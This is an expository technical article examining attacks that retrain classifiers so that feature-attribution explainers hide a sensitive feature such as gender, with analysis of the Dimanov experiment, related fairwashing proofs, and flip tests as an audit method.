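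Differentiating the loss also defeats a trick that works against Grad-CAM, adding the same quantity to every logit. That quantity cancels in $z$, so it cannot reduce Dimanov and colleagues' penalty, and the attacker has to flatten the probabilities themselves. LIME is usually run on those probabilities, so an attack that only shifted the logits would leave its scores unchanged. Dimanov and colleagues said they chose the loss for a related reason, that its gradient contains information about the other classes and might therefore carry over better to other explainers and other people.

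### Small slopes and constant networks

The penalty uses absolute values rather than squares, and the difference matters most for slopes that are already small. Take a single slope $g$ whose best value for accuracy is $g_0>0$, and suppose that moving away from it costs $\tfrac12k(g-g_0)^2$. With the penalty $\alpha|g|$ added, the total is lowest at

$$g=\max\!\left(g_0-\frac{\alpha}{k},\,0\right).$$

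With a squared penalty, $\tfrac12\alpha g^2$, the total loss is lowest at $g=kg_0/(k+\alpha)$, which is never zero. If $k=10$ and $\alpha=3$, the absolute penalty reduces a slope of 0.2 to exactly 0, while the squared penalty reduces it only to about 0.15. This is because the absolute penalty pushes the slope toward zero with a constant force $\alpha$, while the squared penalty's force, $\alpha g$, weakens as the slope shrinks.

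A real network doesn't reach exact zeros like these, because the slopes for different people depend on the same weights. After retraining on Adult with gender as the target, the average penalised slope was still about 0.11. The attack doesn't depend on the L1 norm. Dimanov and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, which shrinks each slope in proportion to its size, and the L∞ norm, which shrinks only the largest slope in the whole dataset. With a suitable $\alpha$ for each, all three norms gave similar results, and L1 reached them slightly faster.

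If $\alpha$ is too large, the network starts to give everybody the same answer. To see why, consider a network with one hidden layer. Its slope for gender is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}=\sum_k v_k\,h'_k\,w_{kj},$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from gender to hidden unit $k$, $h'_k$ is how strongly that unit currently responds, and $v_k$ is the weight from the unit to the output. The attacker would like to shrink the $w_{kj}$, which belong to gender alone. But shrinking the $v_k$ lowers the sum too, and those weights also carry income, education and everything else. In a deep network most of the weights on the way to the output are shared like this. At a moderate $\alpha$ the classification loss protects the shared weights, since shrinking them costs accuracy. At a very large $\alpha$ that protection counts for almost nothing, and training shrinks weights of both kinds until no feature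 affects the output.

A network that ignored only gender would solve the attacker's problem better than a constant network, because it would have the same penalty of zero and a lower classification loss. Training ends up at the constant network because so many weight changes lead there. Dimanov and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ on Adult with gender as the target. The smallest values had no noticeable effect, and the largest gave constant networks. The useful range was about 0.1 to 10, and they used 3 in all their experiments.

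A network that gives everyone the same prediction would pass any check that looked only at the size of gender's attribution. It could also seem reasonably accurate, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and always predicting the lower bracket would be correct for all of them. Dimanov and colleagues guarded against this by measuring how gender ranked in importance among the features, so the attacker's result improves only if gender loses importance relative to the others.

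### Ten sensitive features in four datasets

The four datasets gave ten pairs of dataset and target feature. Adult labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and its target features were age, gender and race. German credit labels borrowers as good or bad risks (age and gender). Bank comes from a bank's marketing campaign (age and marital status). COMPAS contains criminal defendants' records and is named after a risk-scoring tool used in American courts (age, race and sex).

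For each dataset, Dimanov and colleagues trained fully connected networks with zero to nine hidden layers of 100 units each, using ten random initialisations per design. They also penalised large weights during the original training to keep as many weights as possible active, and so leave more directions for manipulation. This prepared the networks for the attack, and a dishonest lender could do the same. The retraining used only the training data, and neither round of training used the separate test set.

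The most detailed results are for gender in the Adult dataset, using networks with five hidden layers. Adult has 14 features, and the ranks appear to run from 0 for the most important to 13 for the least. The counts are fractional because they are averages over the ten initialisations.

| Explainer | Mean rank of gender, before | Mean rank, after | People with gender in the top five, before | In the top five, after |
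|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP (expected gradients) | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |

Before the attack, most explainers ranked gender around fifth or sixth of the 14 features. It rarely came first. Expected gradients ranked it first for about 106 people, and the plain gradient didn't rank it first for anyone. After the attack, every explainer ranked gender last more often than in any other position, and none ranked it first for anyone.

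Gender was hidden least well from LIME, which still ranked it in the top five for about 29 people. In a typical retrained network, gender's highest rank for any person was about third or fourth under LIME, compared with eighth or ninth under the plain gradient. An inspector who ran LIME and looked at the most extreme cases instead of the average would have had some chance of noticing gender. LIME is also the only one of the six that works just by querying the network, since the SHAP row comes from expected gradients and not from KernelSHAP.

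These figures are for people in the training data, where the penalty was applied, so they show the attack at its most favourable. Dimanov and colleagues also published histograms of gender's rank on the Adult test set, which shift towards last place for all six explainers. The average slope that remained after retraining was about the same on training and test data, at 0.110 and 0.111 for gender in Adult and 0.040 and 0.043 for age in COMPAS. The slopes were therefore also shallow for new people, although the researchers had thought retraining might flatten the network's function only around the training points.

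The evidence is thinner for the other nine pairs. The table summarising all ten lists the remaining slope, which is the quantity the attack minimises, but not the ranks from the separate explainers. It also omits the starting slopes, so readers can't tell how far they fell. The top-five counts come without the total number of people, so they can't be converted to percentages. Ranks also don't measure size, so gender could come last even if its attribution was only slightly smaller than those of several other features.

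### Why a penalty on one gradient moved the other scores

A flat slope at each person's record does not by itself guarantee low scores from the other explainers. Suppose gender is coded $t=0$ for women and $t=1$ for men, and it contributes $c\,(3t^2-2t^3)$ to $z$. The slope of this term is $6ct(1-t)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. Every real record has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero and the gradient explainer gives gender a score of zero for everybody. Yet changing $t$ from 0 to 1 shifts $z$ by $c$. Integrated gradients from a woman's record to a man's would include the slopes in between, which add $c$ to gender's attribution. LIME would also detect the difference if its copies included both values.

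A retrained network with steps like this would have fooled only the plain gradient and other methods that work at the record itself. The drop in the other scores suggests that the networks also became flatter away from the records, at least on average. Smoothness is a likely reason. If the slope for gender is at most $\varepsilon$ at a person's record and cannot change by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance, then at distance $t$ it is at most $\varepsilon+\beta t$. Changing gender from 0 to 1 therefore moves the output by at most

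$$\int_0^1(\varepsilon+\beta t)\,dt=\varepsilon+\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

A similar limit applies to integrated gradients. For a straight path of length $D$ from the baseline, gender's attribution is at most $|x_j-x'_j|\,(\varepsilon+\beta D/2)$. Expected gradients average such attributions over many baselines, so they are limited in the same way. Reducing the slope at the records lowers all of these scores together if the network is smooth, meaning $\beta$ is small, but may not affect them at all if the network bends sharply.

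An inspector can learn about other predictions from a low gradient only if there is a known limit on how fast the gradient can change. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone leaves open. They prove that gradients are completely uninformative about differentiable functions in general, even if the slopes have an upper limit. The proof takes any function that gives the right prediction for one person and bends it in a tiny region around that person's record until the gradient matches. The bend can be small enough to leave the predictions for any finite list of other people unchanged, so a zero slope for gender at one applicant's record is compatible with any decisions about everybody else. They extend this result to any finite number of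 explanations. If the gradient can change only so fast, the bend has to spread into the surrounding area, which makes the gradient informative. An inspector who wants to rely on low gradients therefore needs separate evidence that the network is smooth, which a lender's table of attributions doesn't supply.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explainers all fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the record and report its coefficients. The explainers differ in which neighbourhood they use, and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its slopes. The plain gradient uses points vanishingly close to the record. Integrated gradients use the points reached by scaling the whole record down towards zero, and gradient times input uses only those next to the record. LIME and KernelSHAP use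 copies of the record with some features switched off. The penalty acts directly on the smallest of these neighbourhoods, and affects the larger ones only to the extent that the network behaves there as it does at the record. Han and colleagues also prove that a linear explanation which fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, unless the network is itself linear. The shared framework therefore makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that the penalty will also hide the feature from the other explainers.

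It is less obvious why LIME should follow a gradient, since it never computes one. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found the connection for a simplified version of LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. With enough copies, it gives exactly the same scores as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over the same noisy copies. With one feature, the proof is an integration by parts. Let $q(a)$ be the density of a noisy copy $a$ around $x$, with variance $\sigma^2$. Since $q'(a)=-\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,q(a)$,

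$$\mathbb E[f'(a)]=\int f'(a)\,q(a)\,da=\int f(a)\,\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,q(a)\,da=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's score, and the right side is the coefficient in a regression of $f(a)$ on $a$. If a network's output does not change with gender anywhere in the cloud of copies, this version of LIME must give gender a score of zero, even though it never computes a gradient.

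The theorem doesn't cover LIME exactly as people use it. Agarwal and colleagues assumed continuous features, but gender has two recorded values, and the standard software sorts numerical features into bins before fitting. The copies LIME makes of a record can therefore differ from it by a whole unit, so a sharp bend in the model between the two values can affect the explanation. This may be why LIME kept a few more traces of gender than the other explainers.

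Guided backpropagation falls outside Han and colleagues' framework, so it needs a separate explanation. The ordinary slope for gender is a sum over all the routes from gender to the output, and positive and negative routes can cancel. For example, a network with routes worth +5 and −5 has a slope of zero. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back, so it could still give gender a large score. But gender's rank under this explainer fell from 5.6 to 12.6, which might not have happened if retraining had flattened the slope only through cancellation. Retraining more likely weakened the connections from gender into the network, which lowers the score along every route.

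Some audit proposals measure almost exactly the quantity that this attack reduces. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (2020) suggests checking how sensitive each prediction is to the protected attribute, using a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad. The method assumes that the sensitivity is fairly smooth. Averaging would help if the network were flat only in narrow spots around the records, because the copies would land outside them. But the results on unseen people suggest that the network is flat over a wide area, where averaging would do little.

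### Later versions of the experiment

Two groups with overlapping members at the London company Faculty re-ran a version of the attack in 2020, apparently as one experiment reported twice. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, started with a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained on Adult. They changed the penalty because sex has only two values in the data. Instead of a slope, they penalised the difference that sex makes to the output:

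$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell_i+\alpha\,\big|f(x^{(i)}\text{ with sex}=1)-f(x^{(i)}\text{ with sex}=0)\big|\Big),$$

again with $\alpha=3$. The retrained network had the same test accuracy and agreed with the original on more than 98.5% of the data. The Shapley value of sex fell to zero. The gap in demographic parity barely moved, from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, and the Shapley values of marital status and relationship (a column with entries such as "husband" and "wife") went up.

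This confirms that a short retraining can remove a sensitive feature from an explanation while leaving the decisions almost unchanged. Begley and colleagues' penalty builds a flip test into the training objective, which trained the network to stop using the sex column altogether. A Shapley value of zero is then correct, as in the toy example with young and mature people. The original penalty, by contrast, constrains only slopes, so a network could satisfy it and still give different answers to men and women with otherwise identical records.

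Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe how a network can drop a column and keep its decisions. Suppose that gender, $x_1$, can be worked out from the other features of real people by some formula $x_1=\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_d)$. Any model $f$ then has a twin,

$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_d)=f\big(\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_d),x_2,\dots,x_d\big),$$

which treats every real person as $f$ does but has no gender input. Standard SHAP gives gender zero in the twin, while the conditional version, which takes account of how features go together, gives both models the same explanation. When Frye and colleagues tried it on the original and retrained Adult networks, it explained the two similarly. The price is an extra model of how the features depend on one another, and the inspector has to trust that model too.

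Begley and colleagues proposed a different answer, which is to explain the unfairness instead of the prediction. Let $a$ be 0 or 1 for a person's group, and replace the model's output with

$$g_a(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is that group's share of the population. Averaged over everybody, this gives the mean score of group 0 minus the mean score of group 1, which is the demographic parity gap measured on scores. If the features come from randomly chosen people regardless of group, the two halves cancel and the average is zero. Shapley values always add up to the difference between these two situations, so here they add up to the parity gap. The attacker can still move the blame from sex to marital status, as happened in the retrained network, but cannot shrink the total without shrinking the gap. An inspector who knows everyone's group and score could compute the gap directly,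 so the Shapley values add only a division of it among the features. They also offer no protection if the lender has picked the data.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a later variation that avoids changing the network's behaviour on realistic inputs. A four-layer network was trained on the same census data, then fine-tuned only at unrealistic, or off-manifold, points. The fine-tuning reversed the effect of sex at those points from positive to negative, while more than 99% of the test predictions stayed the same. Averaged over 100 test records, the importance of sex fell sharply under two existing forms of SHAP and became negative. A new variant designed to discount unrealistic inputs resisted the change. Dimanov's penalty, by contrast, acts only at real people's records, and the network's behaviour elsewhere changes as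 a result.

The 2020 paper allowed the use of feature-importance explanations to measure or enforce fairness, provided that rigorous tests first established how far someone could manipulate them. Dimanov's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (December 2020), is stricter and recommends that regulators and auditors not use such explanations for these purposes at all.

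## Whether the retrained model still uses the sensitive feature

Dimanov and colleagues argue that their retrained networks still use the sensitive feature and merely conceal that they do. The feature's attributions may instead have fallen because the networks largely stopped using it. The toy example with one young applicant and four mature ones doesn't help decide between these explanations, because its model doesn't depend on age and so conceals nothing.

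In *hidden use*, a retrained network still gives different outputs to a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical, but the slope of its output with respect to gender is close to zero at every real record. In *loss of dependence*, changing gender makes little difference to the output anywhere. The explanations were false if the networks show hidden use and correct if they show loss of dependence.

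### What the retraining cost

Averaged over networks of ten depths, the retraining lowered test accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points and changed 7.4% to 19.0% of the decisions. Each prediction has only two possible values, so every changed decision went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $w$ is the share of all decisions that went from right to wrong and $r$ is the share that went from wrong to right, then $w+r$ is the share of changed decisions and $w-r$ is the accuracy lost, so both shares can be calculated from the two reported figures.

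| Dataset and target feature | Accuracy lost (points) | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 3.1 | 10.7% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Adult, gender | 2.7 | 10.3% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Adult, race | 2.8 | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Bank, age | 2.2 | 7.5% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Bank, marital status | 2.3 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| COMPAS, age | 3.2 | 19.0% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
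| COMPAS, race | 2.7 | 18.4% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.8 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| German credit, age | 5.8 | 17.7% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| German credit, gender | 4.2 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 5.8% |

The German results are very noisy. The loss of 5.8 points has a spread of plus or minus 6.6, so some of those networks may have lost nothing.

Dimanov and colleagues call these changes small and suggest that a model that hides its use of a feature may be the same model with flatter slopes. That description is a poor fit for COMPAS, where nearly one in five decisions changed. They also map one network's decision boundary, which barely moved. But the map reduces all the features to two dimensions, and it comes from an attack on capital gains, which is not a sensitive feature.

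A loss of two or three points can also be large compared with the accuracy that the sensitive feature adds. In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) trained neural networks on three of the same datasets, with and without a sensitive feature. Leaving sex out of Adult lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 82.4%, while predicting the lower income bracket for everyone scored 75.6%. If Dimanov and colleagues' networks were about as accurate, hiding gender removed more than a third of their advantage over that constant prediction, whereas deleting the column would have removed almost none of it. Leaving race out of COMPAS lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, about the same as the 2.7 points lost by hiding it. A network that secretly kept the benefit of a feature should lose less accuracy than one that stopped using it. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and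 the penalty can also weaken other features, but it does not support the idea that the networks still secretly used the sensitive feature.

### Fairness before and after

Dimanov and colleagues computed six fairness metrics for each dataset and target feature before and after retraining. Some networks became less fair, some became fairer, and others stayed about the same, with no consistent pattern. The six metrics usually moved together, and disparate impact varied the most.

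In the example plotted in the conference paper, demographic parity improved and equal opportunity improved somewhat, much as when the researchers removed the feature. In the earlier workshop version, Dimanov and colleagues describe a similar plot, for one initialisation of a network with five hidden layers, but report that both metrics were more often worse after retraining. They add in the appendix that networks with up to five hidden layers became consistently more unfair, while deeper ones gave mixed results. The plot for the shallower networks is hard to reconcile with that claim, because its scale runs from −0.35 to 0.05 and, under the caption's definition, a negative value means that the retrained network is less unfair.

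Another weakness is that the main summary of the fairness results averages *signed* changes. Suppose women's approval rate is 10 points below men's before retraining and 10 points above it afterwards. The signed change is 20 points, although the gap is the same size. Averaging over ten depths can also cancel large changes in opposite directions. The results support the warning that a low attribution doesn't establish fairness, but they don't show that retraining generally preserves the original model's unfairness.

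They also can't show whether a network is hiding its use of gender or no longer depends on it, since a network that ignores gender can be almost as unfair as one that uses it. In Ghili and colleagues' tests on Adult, an ordinary network placed a larger share of men than women in the high-income class, with a gap of 17.3 percentage points. A network trained without the sex column had a gap of 16.7 points, because other features served as proxies for sex. When they trained with the column but gave everybody the same value for sex at prediction time and adjusted the threshold, the gap fell to 10.1 points. A network that stops depending on gender could therefore have a much smaller parity gap or nearly the same one, depending on how much the other features replace gender.

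### The evidence for hidden use

Dimanov and colleagues argued, mainly from accuracy, that the retrained networks still made hidden use of the target feature. They trained comparison networks on data in which everybody had the same value for that feature, keeping the column so that the networks stayed equally complex. With five hidden layers, the retrained networks were clearly more accurate than the comparison networks and close to the originals.

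Results in the workshop appendix, for networks with zero to nine hidden layers, weaken this argument. Among the deeper networks, the originals and the comparison networks were about equally accurate, so the target feature added little or nothing to accuracy. Yet the retrained networks were more accurate than both. Hidden use of gender can't explain why a network outperforms an original that was free to use gender openly. The workshop version suggests that the penalty acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. According to the conference version, the retrained networks' growing lead over the comparison networks suggests that deeper networks extract more from the target feature.

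If the penalty or the extra 100 steps of training can raise accuracy by itself, a lead over the comparison networks is only weak evidence that the retrained network uses gender. A fairer comparison would put the constant-feature networks through the same retraining. A simpler check would be to set everyone's gender to the same value in the retrained network's inputs and measure how much its accuracy drops.

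The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. For age in Bank, the average change is −2.23 points with a spread of 0.40. If that spread is a standard deviation across the ten depths, no depth can have gained accuracy on average, which contradicts the appendix's description of deeper networks. Dimanov and colleagues do not say which accuracy they subtracted from which. The numbers read most naturally as losses, since they describe "little loss in accuracy", but the appendix would fit better if the numbers were gains.

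Their second argument that the retrained networks still use gender is that these networks differed in unfairness from networks with gender held constant. This is weak evidence, because two networks trained in different ways can differ in fairness even if neither uses gender.

The *partial dependence plots* are more direct. Such a plot gives everybody the same value $s$ for the sensitive feature, leaves the rest of each record $u_i$ alone, and averages the outputs:

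$$\mathrm{PD}(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(s,u_i).$$

If gender is coded as 0 for female and 1 for male, then $\mathrm{PD}(1)-\mathrm{PD}(0)$ is the average change in the model's output when everybody is switched from female to male. A nonzero difference in the retrained network would prove that it still uses gender for at least some people. Dimanov and colleagues conclude from their plots that "the model can change significantly with respect to the target attribute", but they give no numbers, and the sentence could mean either that the output varies with the feature or that retraining altered how it varies. The plots also cover only networks with five hidden layers.

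A flat plot would prove much less, because averages can hide opposite effects. If switching to male raises half the scores by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3, the plot is flat although gender affects every score. The method also relies on unrealistic records, such as a "husband" recorded as female. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) manipulate a model's partial dependence plots by altering its predictions on such records. Dimanov and colleagues did not train their networks to do this, so the attack does not undermine their plots, but an inspector couldn't rely on a flat plot from a lender, who could have manipulated it.

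### A function that is flat at both ends

The S-shaped curve from the previous section shows what hidden use would look like to each explainer. Suppose the output is some function of the other features plus

$$g(s)=3s^2-2s^3,$$

with $s=0$ for women and $s=1$ for men. This invented function is flat at both ends but rises by 1 between them. If a third of the people in the data are women, roughly as in Adult, gender gets these scores:

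| Explainer | Score for a woman | Score for a man |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, female baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Expected gradients | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to copies of both genders | 1 | 1 |

Expected gradients give the whole difference whenever the baseline has the other gender, which happens for two-thirds of the baselines for a woman and one-third for a man. The last row shows a simplified version of LIME. If its copies were spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of placed only at 0 and 1, the fitted slope would be 1.2, so it would still detect the rise.

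The table leaves out guided backpropagation, whose score depends on how the network builds the function. A small network can make a similar shape from two ReLU units:

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac14)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac34).$$

This function is flat up to $\tfrac14$, rises by 1, and is flat again from $\tfrac34$. At $s=1$ the two units contribute slopes of $+2$ and $-2$, which cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal, so it gives gender a score of 2 for every man. Another arrangement of units might avoid this, but the penalty does not favour such an arrangement.

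Flat slopes at the data points therefore can't explain why all six explainers ranked gender lower, and the retrained networks probably did lose some of their dependence on it. We don't know how much, because Dimanov and colleagues published the ranks of the attributions but not their sizes. Gender could also have dropped in rank because other features gained importance. LIME still picked up traces of gender, so the networks may still depend on it to some extent.

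The previous section's limit on how far a smooth network's output can move becomes tighter when the slope is zero at both ends. If the slope can't change by more than $\beta$ per unit of $s$, it is at most $\beta s$ in the first half and $\beta(1-s)$ in the second, so the total rise is at most $\beta/4$. A rise of 1 therefore needs $\beta$ to be at least 4, and in the cubic example $\beta$ is 6. A straight line gives the same rise without bending. To hide its use of gender, a network has to bend sharply between the two values, and the training objective rewards this only through the accuracy that gender provides. In real data the bound is less strict because the penalty acts only on records that exist. It flattens the network at a woman's record but not at the imaginary record of an otherwise identical man.

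### The same penalty used to remove a feature

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) used almost the same penalty for the opposite purpose, to make networks actually ignore shortcuts such as a hospital tag in a chest X-ray. Adrian Weller worked on both this study and the Dimanov experiment. The team found that penalising the squared slope for the irrelevant features often left some dependence on them.

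The simplest experiment used a three-layer network and data with two features, the second of which the network was supposed to ignore. Training penalised the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. If the network ignored the feature everywhere, its decision boundary would be a vertical line. Without a separate penalty on large weights, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the network still used the feature. With a strong weight penalty, the boundary became nearly vertical throughout. The same slope penalty can therefore either hide a network's dependence on a feature or actually remove it, and in this case the result depended on how smooth the network was.

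They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose length scale sets how quickly they vary. The output can still change with the irrelevant feature even when the slope is exactly zero at every training point. Their lower bound on this change shrinks only as the length scale grows and the functions become smoother.

In larger experiments, the slope penalty removed much, but not all, of the dependence. One dataset pairs each handwritten digit with a coloured patch that indicates the correct digit during training and a wrong one in the test. An ordinary network classified 15.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.5% with the slope penalty and 96.9% when the penalty was combined with training on altered patches. In a skin-cancer dataset where coloured patches appear only on harmless lesions, the penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without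 a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%. It also lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%, perhaps because it suppressed useful features too.

These were image tasks with strong shortcuts covering many pixels, so the percentages don't carry over to a single column for gender. But given these results, a mixture of the two explanations is the most plausible account of the Dimanov networks. Dimanov and colleagues also used a weight penalty in the original training, which they set at 0.03 for the best validation accuracy. Such a penalty tends to make a network smoother, and a smoother network would be more likely to lose its dependence on gender than to hide it.

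### What a flip test would settle

A flip test could show how much of the dependence survived. Its result is a flip rate, the share of people whose decision changes when the tester switches only the sensitive feature:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(0,u_i)\neq\hat y(1,u_i)\big].$$

The idea of a flip test is older than the Dimanov experiment. *Fairness Testing* (2017) proposed a causal measure of discrimination in software, along with Themis, an open-source tool that generates the tests needed to measure it. Ghili and colleagues use the term "explicit discrimination" for the behaviour that a flip test is meant to detect.

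Dimanov and colleagues had the original and retrained networks but did not report flip rates, the share of decisions that change when gender is changed. Suppose that changing gender flipped 6% of an original network's decisions. A rate still near 6% after retraining would be strong evidence of hidden use, while 2% would suggest that gender had lost some of its influence. A rate near zero would mean that gender no longer decided outcomes for the people tested. The tester should also record the change in score, because gender could shift everyone's score by a few points while pushing few people across the threshold.

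Seeing no flips in a sample doesn't prove that the true flip rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips among $n$ randomly chosen people is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 3,000 people without a flip would make a rate above 0.1% unlikely.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applied a version of the test to Adult by setting sex, race and age to a privileged group's values and scoring each person again. If the decision flips, this proves that those features changed it, and the test needs only two queries per person. Barach also tried to identify the flipped decisions from the share of attribution that went to the protected features. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, this share scored 0.265. It did worse than guessing because it doesn't reflect how close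 a person is to the threshold. Someone far below the threshold can have a large share and no chance of a different decision, while a small contribution can change the decision for someone near it. Ranking people by the change in their score did much better, at 0.963, but this measure had an advantage because it comes from the same two queries as the flips. Attributions can therefore be a poor guide to which decisions flip, even when nobody has manipulated the model.

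The flip test measures something narrower than the fairness metrics do. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on records from the US National Institute of Justice. Changing only the recorded race altered between 0.3% and 2.8% of the predictions. All four models predicted no reoffending more often for white people than for Black people, by 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points. But in the linear discriminant model, every flip went the other way. Changing race from white to Black turned 265 predictions of reoffending into predictions of not reoffending, and changing it from Black to white did the reverse for 354 people. An inspector who looked only at the flips would have concluded that the model favoured Black people, although its overall predictions favoured white people by 4.9 points.

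The gap in that model must have come through the other features, which a flip test holds fixed. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) addresses this limit by working out how a person's seemingly neutral features would have differed if their protected status had been different. This requires a causal account of how the features arise, which an inspector may not have. The plain flip would be enough for the narrower question about the Dimanov networks, since it needs no assumptions about how gender affects a person's job or income.

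## Two models with the same decisions and different explanations

The Dimanov experiment could not settle whether its networks hid their use of gender, but a proof from the same year shows that such hiding is possible. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that, under fairly general conditions, for any classifier there is another classifier that gives the same output for every real input but has a largely different gradient. They wanted to understand why Heo, Joo and Moon had been able to change heatmaps so much with so little loss of accuracy.

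### The directions that real data leave open

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income and tax, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. On a graph of tax against income, all the applicants lie on one line, although the model would accept any point on the graph as input. The line is the data manifold, which has dimension $d=1$, while the input space has dimension $D=2$.

At any applicant's point, the *tangent* direction runs along the line, towards people with more income and proportionally more tax. The *normal* direction leaves the line at a right angle, towards people with more income and less tax, who don't exist. The training data determine how the model's output should change in the tangent direction but not in the normal direction. But the gradient includes both changes. Its income component measures how the output would change if income rose while tax stayed the same,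 which never happens in the data.

For images, most directions are normal to the data manifold. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has $D=784$, and nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. Anders and colleagues found that about 30 directions were enough to describe the neighbourhood of a typical image well, which leaves more than 750 directions about which the data contain almost no information.

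### The theorem and its proof

Let $S$ be the data manifold, $g$ the original classifier and $h^t(x)$ any target explanation the attacker likes. The theorem states that there is another classifier $\tilde g$ with

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \frac1D\sum_{i=1}^D\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\le\frac dD\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in }S .$$

The two classifiers have the same accuracy on any data from the manifold, including data not yet collected. The gradients and the target are first rescaled so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For the digits, the bound is 30/784, or about 0.04.

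The proof constructs the twin directly. Near any real input, choose coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ that run along the manifold and $v_1,\dots,v_{D-d}$ that lead off it, so that $v=0$ on the manifold itself. If $g(u)$ is the original output there and $t_i(u)$ is the slope the attacker wants in direction $v_i$, define

$$G(u,v)=g(u)+\sum_i t_i(u)\,v_i .$$

On the manifold every $v_i$ is zero, so the added sum is zero and $G=g$. The slope of $G$ in direction $v_i$ is $t_i(u)$, as the attacker wanted. In a direction $u_j$ along the manifold, the slope of the added sum is $\sum_i v_i\,\partial t_i/\partial u_j$, which is also zero at $v=0$, so $G$ has the same slope as $g$.

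One set of coordinates may not cover the whole manifold, so the proof builds a $G$ for each patch and blends them with smooth weights that add up to 1. On the manifold, these functions all give the same output and the weights have a constant total, so the blending adds nothing to the slopes. The $D-d$ normal components match the target exactly, and each of the $d$ others is wrong by at most 1, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$.

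Anders and colleagues extended the proof to gradient times input and to a basic version of relevance propagation, but not to integrated gradients, which depend on slopes at points other than the applicant's record.

### What the theorem assumes

The bound applies in coordinates that run along and off the manifold, but an inspector reads explanations in the original features, where the error can be much larger. Suppose the data lie on the diagonal line where all $D$ features are equal, and the original gradient is 0.5 for every feature. That gradient points exactly along the line, so no twin can change it. If the target is −0.5 for every feature, the squared error is 1, however large $D$ is. The bound of $1/D$ holds in the adapted coordinates only because the rescaling shrinks both vectors. An attacker can freely change the part of an explanation that is normal to the manifold. In high dimensions,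 that part is nearly the whole explanation for most targets, but there are some targets the attacker cannot reach.

An error of 0.04 may also be less impressive than it sounds. If a target heatmap has 5% of its pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero, a blank heatmap already has an error of only 0.0125. The bound alone doesn't guarantee a convincing forgery, so the evidence for one has to come from the experiments.

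The theorem also assumes that data lie exactly on the manifold, but real data are noisy. If a record lies a small distance $\delta$ off the manifold, an added slope of $s$ can change the model's output for that record by up to about $s\delta$. An attacker with noisy data therefore has to trade the size of the manipulation against the number of decisions it changes.

The theorem also assumes that $d/D$ is much smaller than 1, which is doubtful for the records lenders use. Adult has 14 features, so if real people's records could vary in ten independent directions, the bound would be 10/14, or about 0.71. That is almost no constraint, since an explanation of all zeros is within 0.25 of every allowed target.

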